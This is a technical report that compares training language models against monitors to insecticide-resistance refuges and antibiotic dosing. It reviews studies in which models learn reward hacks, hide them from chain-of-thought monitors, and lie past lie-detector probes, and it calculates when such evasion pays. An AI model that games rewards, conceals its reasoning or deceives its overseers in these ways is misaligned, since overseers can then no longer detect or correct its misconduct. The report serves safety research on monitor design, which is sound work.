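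The mistake did create some useful controls. The three probe runs had no effective monitoring, and another run had no monitor at all and ended at 98% hacking. Hacking took over in all four of these runs, but in only three of the six truncation runs. If the truncation monitors had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would still occur about one time in six, by the report's own calculation. The monitors may therefore have helped, but the evidence is weak.

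All these runs used a KL penalty so weak, with a beta of 0.0001, that almost nothing held the policies near the reference model. Zhou and Tao note that evasion was common at this setting in earlier experiments with the same training setup, while stronger KL and monitor penalties more often produced honest policies. Their hacking rates therefore cover only a small, weakly regularised part of the range of possible settings.

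### Drift without a monitor

The runs on the task reward alone suggest that reasoning can become uninformative even without a monitor in the reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this directly by training each model twice, once on a reward that matched the instructions and once on one that contradicted them. Neither reward depended on the CoT.

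The experiments used three tasks, each with a faulty reward. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded only for exceeding it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally good and was rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it wrote code and was rewarded for passing some of the tests while failing at least one. The models were the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, with three seeds for each combination.

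Models trained on the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct rewards. A monitor reading the CoT flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, some outputs were three times the limit, even though the CoT included reasoning about how to stay within it. In some of the coding runs, the CoT shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

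Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models' tendency to reason about what the prompt asks for, even as training changes what they produce. The reward depends only on the output, so nothing trains the reasoning to reflect that change. Two further results fit this explanation. A more capable monitor improved their combined measures of detection by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that most of the information was missing from the text. And when they described the faulty reward in some of the training prompts, the models began to mention it in their reasoning and the monitor's true positive rate (TPR) rose to 85%.

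The "drift" in these experiments was in the output, which moved away from the instructions while the CoT stayed close to them. The CoT didn't start out revealing hacks and later stop, because the models hardly hacked at first. The faulty rewards contradicted the task on every training prompt, whereas a developer would expect far less consistent errors in a large collection of tasks. Detection was still poor for two of the three models when the word limit was removed from the prompt, which left no open contradiction. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list training that shortens the CoT as another cause of lost monitorability and report that further training can repair much of the damage.

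A KL penalty may make this problem worse. The penalty usually covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so it pulls the CoT towards what the reference model would have written, which is normally an honest-looking attempt at the task. If a model can find a hack without reasoning about it, the task reward doesn't counteract this pull. In coding experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, policies learned to hack both with and without a KL penalty, but in all three seeds the reasoning hid the hacking more often with the penalty. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of misleading reasoning. A KL penalty can hold back rare evasive responses, as the previous section described, but these results suggest it can also preserve innocent-looking reasoning around a hack the model has already learned.

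### Spillover from training on outputs

Training against a monitor that reads only the output can still alter the CoT. This appears to be a safe compromise because the CoT is left untouched for a second monitor to read. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) identify two ways the alteration can happen in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. The same group first reported the effect in a research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*.

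Training a model to produce safe-looking outputs may also make its chain of thought (CoT) look safer, for two reasons. First, the same parameters produce both, so the training may make all the model's text look safer. Second, each part of the output depends on the CoT before it. A safe-looking CoT makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the CoT along with the output.

The second route follows from the form of the policy gradient. If T is the task reward and P is a penalty on the output, the update is the average of

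(T − P) × [gradient of ln π(CoT) + gradient of ln π(output given CoT)]

The output penalty therefore multiplies the gradient for the CoT too. Suppose a model solves a task by using a leaked answer, and half of its CoTs mention the leak. Suppose also that the output mentions the leak 80% of the time when the CoT does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If every response gets 1 for solving the task and loses 1 when its output mentions the leak, the average reward is 0.2 when the CoT mentions the leak and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training then favours CoTs that don't mention the leak, even though the reward is computed without reading the CoT.

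Each route has its own remedy. The "mind and face" method uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so a penalty on the output cannot change the reasoning through shared parameters. "Reward targeting" removes the output penalty from the part of the update that applies to the CoT, so the CoT's gradient in the formula is multiplied by T alone.

Drori and colleagues tested these remedies in three environments, with ten runs for each setting. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could succeed reliably only by reading the answer from the program that checked it. Penalising references to this in the output also reduced them in the CoT, though the model kept submitting the right answer. Combining the two remedies prevented the spillover and kept the reward high.

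The second environment trained a model to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded form disappeared from the CoT too, and the two remedies together restored most of it at the same reward. This is a weaker example of obfuscation because the penalised behaviour was writing that expression, so when the model stopped writing it, the behaviour had arguably stopped too. The experiment does show that an output penalty can change how a model reasons.

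In the third environment, a smaller Qwen3 model answered questions whose correct answers were random but appeared in a hint. With an output penalty, it kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Each remedy alone kept the CoT informative but lowered the reward somewhat. Combining them also kept the CoT informative but brought the training reward close to zero. Drori and colleagues write in their abstract that the remedies improve monitorability and task performance over regular training, which is a fair description of two of the three environments.

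### Obfuscation on tasks outside training

Zhou and Tao cite evidence that obfuscation can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, even when training penalises only the output. This spread makes the problem harder for developers. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and four kinds of multiple-choice question. Each question came with extra information, such as a leaked score or the user's opinion. The models were told to ignore this information but rewarded for choosing the answer it pointed to.

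An overseer model penalised any text that revealed the hack. In some runs it read the CoT, and in others only a summary written after the CoT. The researchers trained each policy on three of the four kinds of question, along with 800 ordinary ones. They then tested it on the fourth kind and on a new set in which a user stated a dangerous medical belief, so agreeing could cause harm. They repeated the whole procedure with four seeds.

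When the overseer read the CoT, policies hacked almost as often as possible on their training tasks, while a CoT monitor flagged almost nothing. The same pattern appeared on unseen tasks and when the overseer read only the summary. On a medical question about burns, one model feigned uncertainty about basic first aid in its reasoning before choosing the user's mistaken answer.

The published curves for the unseen tasks come from the clearest of the four runs, so they show what can happen rather than what usually happens. The extra information also appeared inside the same markers in all four kinds of question, so a policy might have learned a rule about those markers. When the researchers moved the information into ordinary prose, the obfuscation still carried over but less strongly. For the larger model trained against a CoT overseer, it carried over clearly on two of the four unseen tasks.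 None of the hacks required reasoning, which makes them easier to hide than misconduct that a model has to work out in writing.

This kind of carry-over would follow from Mallen and Shlegeris's argument. A developer therefore cannot confine the risk by training against a monitor on only a few tasks, because the policy may also obfuscate on tasks where no monitor affected the reward.

### Evidence from large-scale training

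Most of these experiments used fairly small models and built a hack into the task. The best evidence about production training comes from an accident at OpenAI. During part of the reinforcement learning for several released models, the graders that set the reward had access to the CoT. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this probably did not substantially damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* largely agrees, and its author estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised.

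OpenAI found that graders with access to the CoT disagreed with graders without it about as often as two differently worded graders without access disagreed with each other. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the CoT, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. A grader that happens to see the CoT may hardly use it, whereas the monitors in Anwar and colleagues' experiments judged every CoT, and their verdicts counted at least as much as the task. This difference in pressure could explain much of the difference in outcome.

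Redwood Research also points out that OpenAI's comparison between graders could not detect an effect on 1% of scores, and that even a small effect adds up in a very large training run. Different properties of the CoT may also respond to training at different speeds. The experiments examined traits such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but not whether a model would stop mentioning a misaligned goal it had rarely mentioned before. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed such statements. It adds that spillover from ordinary training on outputs could plausibly matter more than the accident did, and warns developers against focusing too heavily on keeping graders away from the CoT.

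## Refuges: leaving part of the population untreated

Farmers who grow Bt crops often plant some of the ordinary crop nearby as a refuge. Insects that feed on the ordinary plants survive even if they can't resist the Bt toxin, so the refuge supplies susceptible insects that can mate with the few resistant ones from the Bt fields. The closest counterpart in training is to leave the monitor's score out of the reward in some episodes. However, training has nothing like mating, which is the main way a successful refuge slows the spread of resistance.

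### How mating holds resistance back

Insects inherit two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose one in a thousand copies of a certain gene gives resistance to the toxin. In a population of a million, about one insect has two resistant copies, about 2,000 have one, and the rest have none. Suppose also that a tenth of the insects hatch in the refuge and all survive there, while the Bt crop kills every insect without a resistant copy. The outcome depends on how many insects with one resistant copy survive on the crop.

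| Resistant copies | Hatch on Bt crop | Survive on Bt crop if one copy gives no protection | Survive on Bt crop if one copy protects fully | Survive in refuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 | 200 |
| None | 898,200 | 0 | 0 | 99,800 |

Biologists call resistance recessive if one copy of the resistance gene gives no protection. In that case, the single survivor from the Bt crop emerges among 100,000 refuge insects and will almost certainly mate with a fully susceptible one. Their offspring each inherit one resistant copy, so any that hatch on the Bt crop die. Over the whole population, the frequency of the resistant copy rises only from 0.1% to about 0.101%. Without a refuge, only insects with two copies would survive, so they could mate only with each other and all their offspring would be resistant.

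If one copy protects fully, resistance is dominant, and 1,800 more insects survive on the Bt crop. Mating with refuge insects no longer cancels their advantage, because half of the offspring inherit the resistant copy and can live on Bt plants. The frequency of that copy rises to almost 1% in one generation. It would have jumped to about 50% without the refuge, but a refuge of this size can't keep resistance rare for long when the frequency rises tenfold each generation.

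Most real cases fall between these two, on a scale of dominance, h, that runs from 0 for recessive to 1 for dominant. The genetic model by Campagne and colleagues shows how little dominance it takes to undermine a refuge. While resistance is rare and costs the insect nothing, the model gives approximately:

growth of resistance per generation = (treated share ÷ refuge share) × (q + ε)

Here q is the frequency of the resistant copy, and ε equals F + h − Fh, where h is dominance and F is the tendency of resistant insects to mate with each other. With a 20% refuge, a starting frequency of one in 10,000 and ε at zero, resistance grows by 0.04% per generation and takes about 2,500 generations to reach 10%. If h and F are both 0.025, ε is about 0.05, resistance grows by about 20% per generation, and it reaches 10% in about 30 generations.

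Deviations this small are hard to find in the field. According to Campagne and colleagues, many genetic surveys of moth pests could detect only values of F above 0.1. The European corn borer seemed to mate at random in such a survey, but later work found that it mates mostly within about 50 metres, which could mean that F is around 0.05.

### Refuge size and the record in the field

Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, simulated how many generations resistance would take to rise from a frequency of 0.001 to above 0.5 with refuges of different sizes. With a 10% refuge, recessive resistance took 129 generations. Partly dominant resistance took 7, using a dominance (h) of 0.26 measured in an American bollworm on Bt cotton. That bollworm has about three generations a year, so 7 generations is little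 more than two years. Even with a 70% refuge, partly dominant resistance took only 61 generations, fewer than the 70 that recessive resistance took with a 5% refuge.

Field results broadly agree. Practical resistance is resistance that has evolved in the field and makes a Bt crop less effective, enough to matter for pest control. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports that cases rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. The 26 cases involve 11 pest species in seven countries. Carrière and Tabashnik cite a review in which resistance was recessive in six of nine cases where resistant insects stayed below 1% of the population, but in none of five cases of practical resistance.

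The African stem borer is the clearest example of dominant resistance. Campagne, Kruger and colleagues (2013), in *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca*, crossed resistant borers from South Africa with susceptible ones from Kenya and reared the offspring on Bt corn stems. Of the larvae with one resistant parent, 38% survived, compared with 25% of those with two resistant parents and none of the 120 with two susceptible parents. The 38% figure is uncertain because those larvae came from only two successful pairings. Still, if resistance were recessive, the toxin should have killed nearly all of them.

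From 1998 to 2004, Bt corn made up less than 30% of the crop where this resistance evolved, so ordinary corn was common even though many South African farmers did not plant the refuges they were supposed to. With ε at 1, the formula above predicts that resistance would still have grown by about 43% per generation, which is close to the growth estimated from field data in the 2016 modeling paper.

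The evidence for the western corn rootworm is less direct. Gassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, collected beetles from four Iowa fields where farmers had reported severe damage to Bt corn, and from five other fields. Larvae from the damaged fields survived on the same type of Bt corn about three times as often as larvae from the other fields. All four damaged fields had grown it for at least three years in a row. The researchers suggest that farmers planted too few refuges and that resistance was not recessive. They did not ask these farmers about refuges, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

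In northern China, refuges seem to have stopped the spread of resistance that was dominant and already common. Guan and colleagues tracked a mutation in the cotton bollworm that gives dominant resistance to the toxin in Bt cotton. Its frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016, then stayed at 10% until 2020. Over the same period, farmers replaced much of their cotton with corn and other crops that bollworms eat and that don't make Bt toxins. This increased the effective refuge from an average of 66% in 2007–2015 to 85% in 2016–2019.

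Guan and colleagues then simulated the mutation's spread. With ordinary cotton as the only refuge, the simulation predicted that the mutation's frequency would pass 75% by 2009. With the other crops included, it predicted 13% in 2020, close to the observed 10%. Changes in insecticide spraying did not explain the halt. However, the farmers had switched crops for economic reasons, so this was not a controlled test of refuge size.

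The Chinese bollworms also differed from the African stem borers in that resistance made them less fit on plants without the toxin. Bollworms with two copies of the mutation were 36% less fit on those plants than susceptible ones, whereas researchers found no such disadvantage in the stem borers. A large refuge can therefore select against resistance in the bollworms but only dilute it in the stem borers.

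### Who bears the cost

A refuge protects some insects that farmers would rather kill. Zhou, Alphey and colleagues (2018) note in *Combining the high-dose/refuge strategy and self-limiting transgenic insects in resistance management* that refuges typically suffer more pest damage and that growers keep pressing to make them smaller. Each grower bears that damage now, while the benefit comes later and is shared by all growers in the area.

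*Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) compared how four countries handle refuges. India required them, and approved seed companies supplied refuge seed in a separate bag, but nobody checked whether growers planted it. Most of the more than 7 million cotton growers did not plant it, and the pink bollworm quickly became resistant. Brazil left refuges voluntary, and as few as 20% of growers may have followed the recommendations. In the United States, seed companies must refuse certain Bt seed to growers who repeatedly break the rules, but those growers can buy from another company.

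Australia wrote the refuge requirements into growers' contracts and audited compliance. From 1996 to 2003, when the country's Bt cotton produced only one toxin, farmers had to plant at least 70% of their cotton as non-Bt cotton, and bollworm resistance to the toxin stayed rare.

Mixing ordinary seed into each bag of Bt seed creates a refuge without leaving the decision to the grower. Chinese farmers did something similar by accident when they bought cheap second-generation hybrid cotton seed, a quarter of which grew into plants without the toxin. Pink bollworm resistance then declined. However, mixtures may speed up the evolution of resistance in pests whose larvae crawl from plant to plant.

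A developer can enforce a refuge more easily, since the training program controls which episodes use the monitor's score. The incentive problem is similar, though, because leaving some episodes unmonitored allows more visible misconduct now in return for a monitor that may keep working later.

### Competition without mating

When an evasive hack earns a high reward, training makes that same hack more likely, without first combining it with an honest answer to produce a half-evasive response that the monitor can catch. The nearest biological case is a population in which resistant insects mate only with each other, so mating cannot dilute resistance even if the toxin kills every one-copy insect. In the formula above, F is 1 for such a population, so ε is also 1 whatever the dominance, and resistance with a 10% refuge grows tenfold in each generation.

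Competition does carry over. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so training that makes one response more likely makes others less likely. An unmonitored episode can therefore hold back evasion, but only if another response earns more than evasion does in that episode. In both settings, the untreated share holds back evasion or resistance when:

untreated share × cost of evading there > treated share × advantage of evading there

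The rest of this comparison, including the example that follows, is the report's own analysis.

### Monitoring only some episodes

In a hypothetical coding task, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6. A plain hack, such as hardcoding answers to the visible tests, always earns 1 before any penalty from the monitor. An evasive hack earns 0.9 on average because its disguise sometimes breaks the code. The monitor flags 95% of plain hacks but never flags evasive hacks or honest answers, and each flag subtracts 1 from the reward. If the monitor's score counts in a randomly chosen share m of episodes, the plain hack's average reward falls to 1 − 0.95m. The average rewards for honest attempts and evasive hacks don't change.

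| Share of episodes monitored | Honest answer | Plain hack | Evasive hack | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | Plain hack |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.905 | 0.9 | Plain hack |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Evasive hack |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.9 | Evasive hack |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 | Evasive hack |

The evasive hack earns more than the plain one once the monitored share exceeds about 10.5%, which is the reward lost by evading, 0.1, divided by 0.95. Below that share, misconduct continues but stays visible. At 10%, the plain hack leads by only 0.005, so training would favour it very slowly, and a slightly better disguise would reverse the result. Honesty never earns the most, because the evasive hack earns 0.3 more at every share.

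This trade-off is much worse than the one a farmer makes. A farmer with a 10% refuge accepts extra damage on a tenth of the land and protects the rest. The developer in this example has to leave about 90% of episodes unmonitored, and the policy ends up hacking in every episode, monitored or not, because one set of weights produces every response. In return, the monitor still catches 95% of the hacks, which is useful to a developer who plans to repair the tests or discard the model, but not to one who intends to release it unchanged.

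The example also assumes that the policy cannot tell in which episodes the monitor's score affects the reward. If it could, it might learn to hack openly in the unmonitored episodes and evasively in the others, which would remove the benefit of the refuge. The same problem arises when insects stay where they hatched, because refuge insects then never reach the resistant ones. Monitored and unmonitored episodes should therefore use the same tasks and prompts.

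Under GRPO, the result depends on whether the developer picks individual responses or whole groups to monitor. With individual responses, evasive hacks earn a higher average reward than plain ones within each group once 10.5% of responses are monitored. With whole groups, dividing by each group's standard deviation makes a small difference in reward in an unmonitored group count about as much as a large one in a monitored group. If an unmonitored group is split evenly between plain and evasive hacks, the plain hacks' reward of 1 becomes an advantage of +1, and the evasive hacks' reward of 0.9 becomes −1. In a monitored group with the same split, evasive hacks lead by a reward margin several times larger, but their average advantage is only about +0.9. The developer could therefore monitor about half of such groups before evasive hacks had the higher average advantage overall. This effect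 shrinks if the groups also contain failed honest attempts, which widen the spread of rewards.

The outcome also depends on how rare evasion is at the start. If the policy never happens to write an evasive hack, honest answers outcompete plain hacks once the monitored share exceeds about 42%, so monitoring 60% of episodes would be enough. If evasion does appear, lowering the share from 100% to 60% reduces its lead over plain hacks from 0.85 to 0.47 but leaves its lead over honesty at 0.3, so evasion would spread more slowly only while plain hacks were still common.

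### The nearest experiments

A short search found no experiment that varied the share of monitored episodes. The closest evidence is from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which varied how often a monitor flagged responses and the size of the penalty for each flag. Halving the penalty has the same effect on average reward as monitoring half of the episodes, so these experiments give indirect evidence about the effect of monitoring only some episodes.

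The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems, without chain of thought. The task had a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. The model discovered this hack without being prompted or fine-tuned towards it. The reward was 3 for passing the tests, real or replaced, plus 0.5 for code that compiled. Each setting had ten runs.

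Light penalties and monitors that flagged few hacks did not reduce hacking. The policies learned the hack openly, without first learning to evade, as the example predicts when only a small share of episodes is monitored. In a test on saved responses, the least sensitive probe had caught only 13% of hacks, roughly as many as a very accurate monitor would catch if it ran in 13% of episodes. The comparison is limited because a probe tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time, while random sampling is equally likely to miss every kind.

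Stronger penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed hacking in more runs. With probes, a larger role for the monitor in the reward was also weakly correlated (−0.24) with larger changes in the model's activations that lowered the suspicion score. These results give some support to the trade-off in the example.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. With 90% accuracy, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. By the same figures, a perfect monitor would have to run in more than 65% of episodes for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacks, since an honest attempt without false alarms earns about 1.55 and a hack earns 3.5 minus 3 times the monitored share. Neither calculation accounts for evasion, because random errors give a policy no pattern to exploit.

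A direct test would keep the monitor and penalty fixed, vary the share monitored from none to all, and use hidden tests to count the hacks that the monitor misses. It would need many runs per setting because results differed so much between seeds in the experiments described earlier. It should also compare monitoring whole groups with monitoring individual responses.

### Honest examples as a refuge

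A refuge of honest answers would be more useful than one of open hacks. A developer can build a refuge of honest answers by adding problems the model can solve honestly or by training the model directly on honest solutions.

Wong and colleagues tested the first approach by replacing some of their problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, 60% of runs on the easier problems ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the harder ones. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier problems. The researchers doubled the length of these runs to see whether hacking had only been delayed, but the hacking rate hardly changed.

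In the worked example, making honest attempts more successful has a similar effect. If they earned 0.95 instead of 0.6, they would earn more than the evasive hack at every monitored share, and more than the plain hack once the share exceeded about 5%. The developer would no longer have to choose between visible and hidden misconduct.

However, GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group earns the same reward, so easy problems that the model always solves add no pressure towards honesty. Easy problems also don't change the reward for hacking on hard ones, so they help there only if honest habits carry over from easy problems to hard ones. Wong and colleagues measured hacking on the same test problems throughout, but this comparison used only one small model and one type of loophole.

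Training directly on honest solutions resembles a steady arrival of susceptible insects. Suppose a policy either answers honestly or hacks evasively, and x is the probability that it evades. Let g be the reward gap in favour of evasion, and λ the strength of the training on honest solutions relative to the training on reward. In the same idealised setting as the replicator equation:

rate of change of x = g × x × (1 − x) − λ × x

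The first term is selection for evasion, and the second is the reduction in evasion from the honest examples. If λ is smaller than g, evasion settles at a probability of 1 − λ/g. With the example's gap of 0.3 and a λ of 0.1, the policy ends up evading two-thirds of the time. If λ is at least as large as g, evasion dies out, however common it was at the start.

The honest solutions have to cover the tasks where hacking raises the reward, which are often the hardest to solve honestly. Otherwise the policy could learn to imitate honest solutions on familiar problems and keep hacking on the rest.

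A KL penalty can limit evasion but, unlike honest examples, can never remove it. As the earlier calculations showed, it also protects poorly when the reference model already evades fairly often. Honest examples therefore protect better against evasion that is already common, provided the developer can obtain them for the right tasks. But a KL penalty needs no new data, and a developer can apply it to every task, including those for which nobody has an honest solution.

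## High doses: how strong a monitor must be

A refuge slows resistance only if the Bt crop kills most of the insects that carry one copy of the resistance gene. A crop usually counts as high-dose for a pest if it kills at least 95% of these insects. Seed companies therefore try to make the plants produce far more toxin than a susceptible insect can survive. A developer who trains against a monitor needs a similar standard for how much misconduct the monitor must catch. The most detailed evidence comes from lie-detector experiments, where the necessary detection rate was about twice what the rewards alone would suggest.

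### Crops that fall short

The same crop can be high-dose for one pest and not for another. Dively, Venugopal and Finkenbinder (2016), in *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins*, explain that Bt corn that produces Cry protein toxins meets the high-dose standard for the European corn borer but not for the corn earworm, which tolerates the toxins better. Resistance management had worked well against the corn borer. To track resistance in the earworm, the researchers planted Bt sweet corn beside matching ordinary corn on Maryland research farms every year from 1996 to 2016 and inspected the ears.

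When Bt sweet corn first went on sale, it gave more than 95% control of earworms in most field trials. Between 2008 and 2011, the share of undamaged ears on single-toxin Bt corn in Maryland ranged from 8% to 73%. Over the whole period, earworms damaged a growing share of the Bt ears, ate more of each one and survived to later stages of growth. Neither earworm numbers nor differences between corn varieties explained the change. Dively and colleagues think the corn's moderate dose of toxin probably contributed, along with the wide planting of Bt corn and cotton and declining compliance with refuge rules, but the field data aren't enough to separate these causes.

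Even a crop that meets the standard only slows resistance. Suppose there is a 20% refuge and mating is random. If 5% of insects with one copy of the resistance gene survive on the crop, the gene becomes about 20% more common each generation, by the earlier refuge formula. If 25% survive, its frequency doubles each generation.

The standard applies to partly resistant insects, which carry one copy of the resistance gene. A crop could kill 95% of all insects and still fail the standard if most of these survived. A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is an average over whatever misconduct the test set contains. Its detection rate on the kinds of misconduct it misses most often is a closer counterpart to the crop standard. This comparison and the later ones between drugs and monitors are this report's own analysis.

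### The dispute over aggressive drug treatment

Doctors have followed similar advice since the early days of antimicrobial drugs, when Paul Ehrlich urged them to "hit hard". A high dose kills susceptible microbes before many of them can mutate, and it may also kill partly resistant ones. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, argue that evolutionary theory does not support this as a general rule. They write the probability that resistance emerges in a patient as

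1 − e^(−H), where H = D + S

D is the hazard from resistant microbes that arise during treatment. It is the rate at which resistant mutants appear multiplied by the chance that each escapes early extinction, summed over the course of treatment. S is the hazard from resistant microbes already present at the start. If there are n of them and each escapes with probability π, S equals −n ln(1 − π). With 10 such microbes, the chance that at least one escapes is about 40% if π is 5%, and about 89% if π is 20%.

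A higher dose leaves fewer susceptible microbes to reproduce, so fewer new mutants arise. But those microbes were also competing with the resistant ones, so killing them raises each resistant microbe's chance of escape. Biologists call this competitive release. The two effects usually make the risk of resistance highest at an intermediate dose, in which case the best dose is either the highest the patient can tolerate or the lowest that still works.

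Day and Read simulated an infection twice, changing only how much drug the resistant strain could withstand. The highest tolerable dose was best if it could suppress the resistant strain; otherwise, the lowest effective dose was better. In the second case, high doses led to fewer outbreaks of the resistant strain, but those outbreaks were very large. An earlier model by Ankomah and Levin favoured high doses. Day and Read reply that this model counted a single resistant microbe as the emergence of resistance, so it left out what happens once the resistant strain's competitors are gone.

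Later work found that the best dose depends on more conditions. Scire, Hozé and Uecker (2019), in *Aggressive or moderate drug therapy for infectious diseases?*, put a version of Day and Read's model inside an epidemic model. Sometimes a low dose minimised the risk of resistance within each patient, but a higher dose was better for the population. Milder treatment can prolong infections, so patients infect more people, and resistance can arise in each new infection. Czuppon, Day and colleagues (2023), in *A stochastic analysis of the interplay between antibiotic dose, mode of action*, found that resistant cells survive best when competition limits cell division and the drug kills cells instead of stopping their growth.

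The medical evidence is divided too. Scire and colleagues cite *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment where low doses reduced resistance in rodent malaria without harming the animals' health. The review *Unraveling the Nature of Antibiotics* instead defends the highest tolerated dose for the shortest course, citing a study in which children who received less than the recommended dose of certain antibiotics had about six times the odds of carrying penicillin-resistant bacteria. Lower doses can at least be clinically adequate. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effect of Amoxicillin Dose and Treatment Duration* summarises a trial of 824 children with pneumonia, in which 12.6% on a lower dose and 12.4% on a higher one needed more antibiotics, though that comparison did not concern resistance.

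Both of Day and Read's effects have counterparts in training. A monitor that quickly makes open hacking unprofitable leaves fewer hacks from which evasive variants could develop, but it also removes evasion's main competitor. The low-dose option transfers badly to training. In Day and Read's example, the patient's immune system can clear the infection, so the drug need not clear it alone. In training, nothing removes the open hacks that a weak monitor leaves in place unless honest answers already earn more.

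### Detection rate and size of penalty

A monitor's "dose" could mean its TPR or the size of the penalty for each flag. Developers can raise the penalty by changing one number, but misconduct the monitor never flags still goes unpenalized. In the earlier coding example, honest attempts earn 0.6 on average, open hacks earn 1 and evasive hacks earn 0.9. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of open hacks, no evasive hacks and, this time, 5% of honest answers.

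| Penalty per flag | Honest answer | Open hack | Evasive hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −8.5 | 0.9 |

A penalty of 1 already makes open hacking pointless. Raising it to 10 doesn't affect the evasive hack, but false alarms lower the average reward for honest answers by another 0.45, so the evasive hack's lead over honest answers grows from 0.35 to 0.8.

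A larger penalty can help if the disguise is imperfect. Let P be the penalty, d the share of evasive hacks that the monitor flags, and f its false positive rate (FPR). Honesty earns more than evasion when

(d − f) × P > 0.3

where 0.3 is evasion's lead before any penalty. If the monitor flags 10% of evasive hacks and 5% of honest answers, a penalty above 6 is enough. If it flags evasive hacks no more often than honest answers, no penalty is large enough. This may be why heavier penalties produced more honest policies in some of the earlier experiments: the evasive responses there may still have drawn more flags than honest ones.

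Under GRPO, a very large penalty also shrinks the other differences in advantage within a group. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and a group contains a working solution, a failed honest attempt, an evasive hack and an open hack. If the penalty for the open hack is 1, the working solution's advantage exceeds the failed attempt's by 2. If the penalty is 10, the open hack's reward raises the standard deviation so much that the difference falls to about 0.24. Training would then do little to favour working code over failed code until open hacks became rare.

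### Labelling with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave varied the TPR directly. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples that other language models wrote. In each one, an AI assistant has background facts, at least one of them awkward, and a user asks a question that touches on them. Each example includes a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples, kept 5% for evaluation and used the rest to train policies, mostly from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

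The probe influenced training only through the labels. The researchers imagined a cheap labeller who falls for lies and an expensive one who recognises them, with the expensive labeller reviewing whatever the probe flags. They gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth a reward of 1 and a detected lie a reward of −1. The probability that the simulated labeller prefers the lie is then

e^(reward of lie) ÷ (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

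This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper's text gives 5% for the second figure, but *Avoiding AI Deception*, a post about the study, has labellers preferring the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, which matches the formula.)

The policies trained with GRPO switched abruptly from lying often to lying rarely as the TPR rose. One policy trained with a TPR of 57% lied in 93% of its responses on a set of 100 prompts, and one trained with a TPR of 95% lied in 8%. The original Llama model lied about 22% of the time. The switch happens at a TPR of about 70% to 75% according to the main text, but nearer 60% for the same kind of reward model according to an appendix, so the threshold is uncertain.

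### Why catching a third of lies is not enough

The rewards alone suggest a much lower threshold. If every lie has the same chance t of detection, lying earns on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

The truth earns 1, which is more than the average lie earns once the TPR exceeds one third. The threshold is similar for labellers' preferences, which favour the truth more than half the time once the TPR exceeds about 38%. At a TPR of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1, yet policies trained near that level could still lie in most of their responses.

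They could do so because some lies are harder to detect than others. Suppose the probe always catches 70% of the lies in the dataset and never catches the other 30%. The lies it misses earn 2 every time, so a policy that learns to tell only those lies does better than an honest one. GRPO can find such lies through sampling, whereas DPO trains on one fixed pair per prompt and mostly learns how often labellers prefer lies overall. By the formula above, labellers would prefer the lie about 23% of the time at a TPR of 82%, and a DPO policy trained at that TPR lied in 15% of responses.

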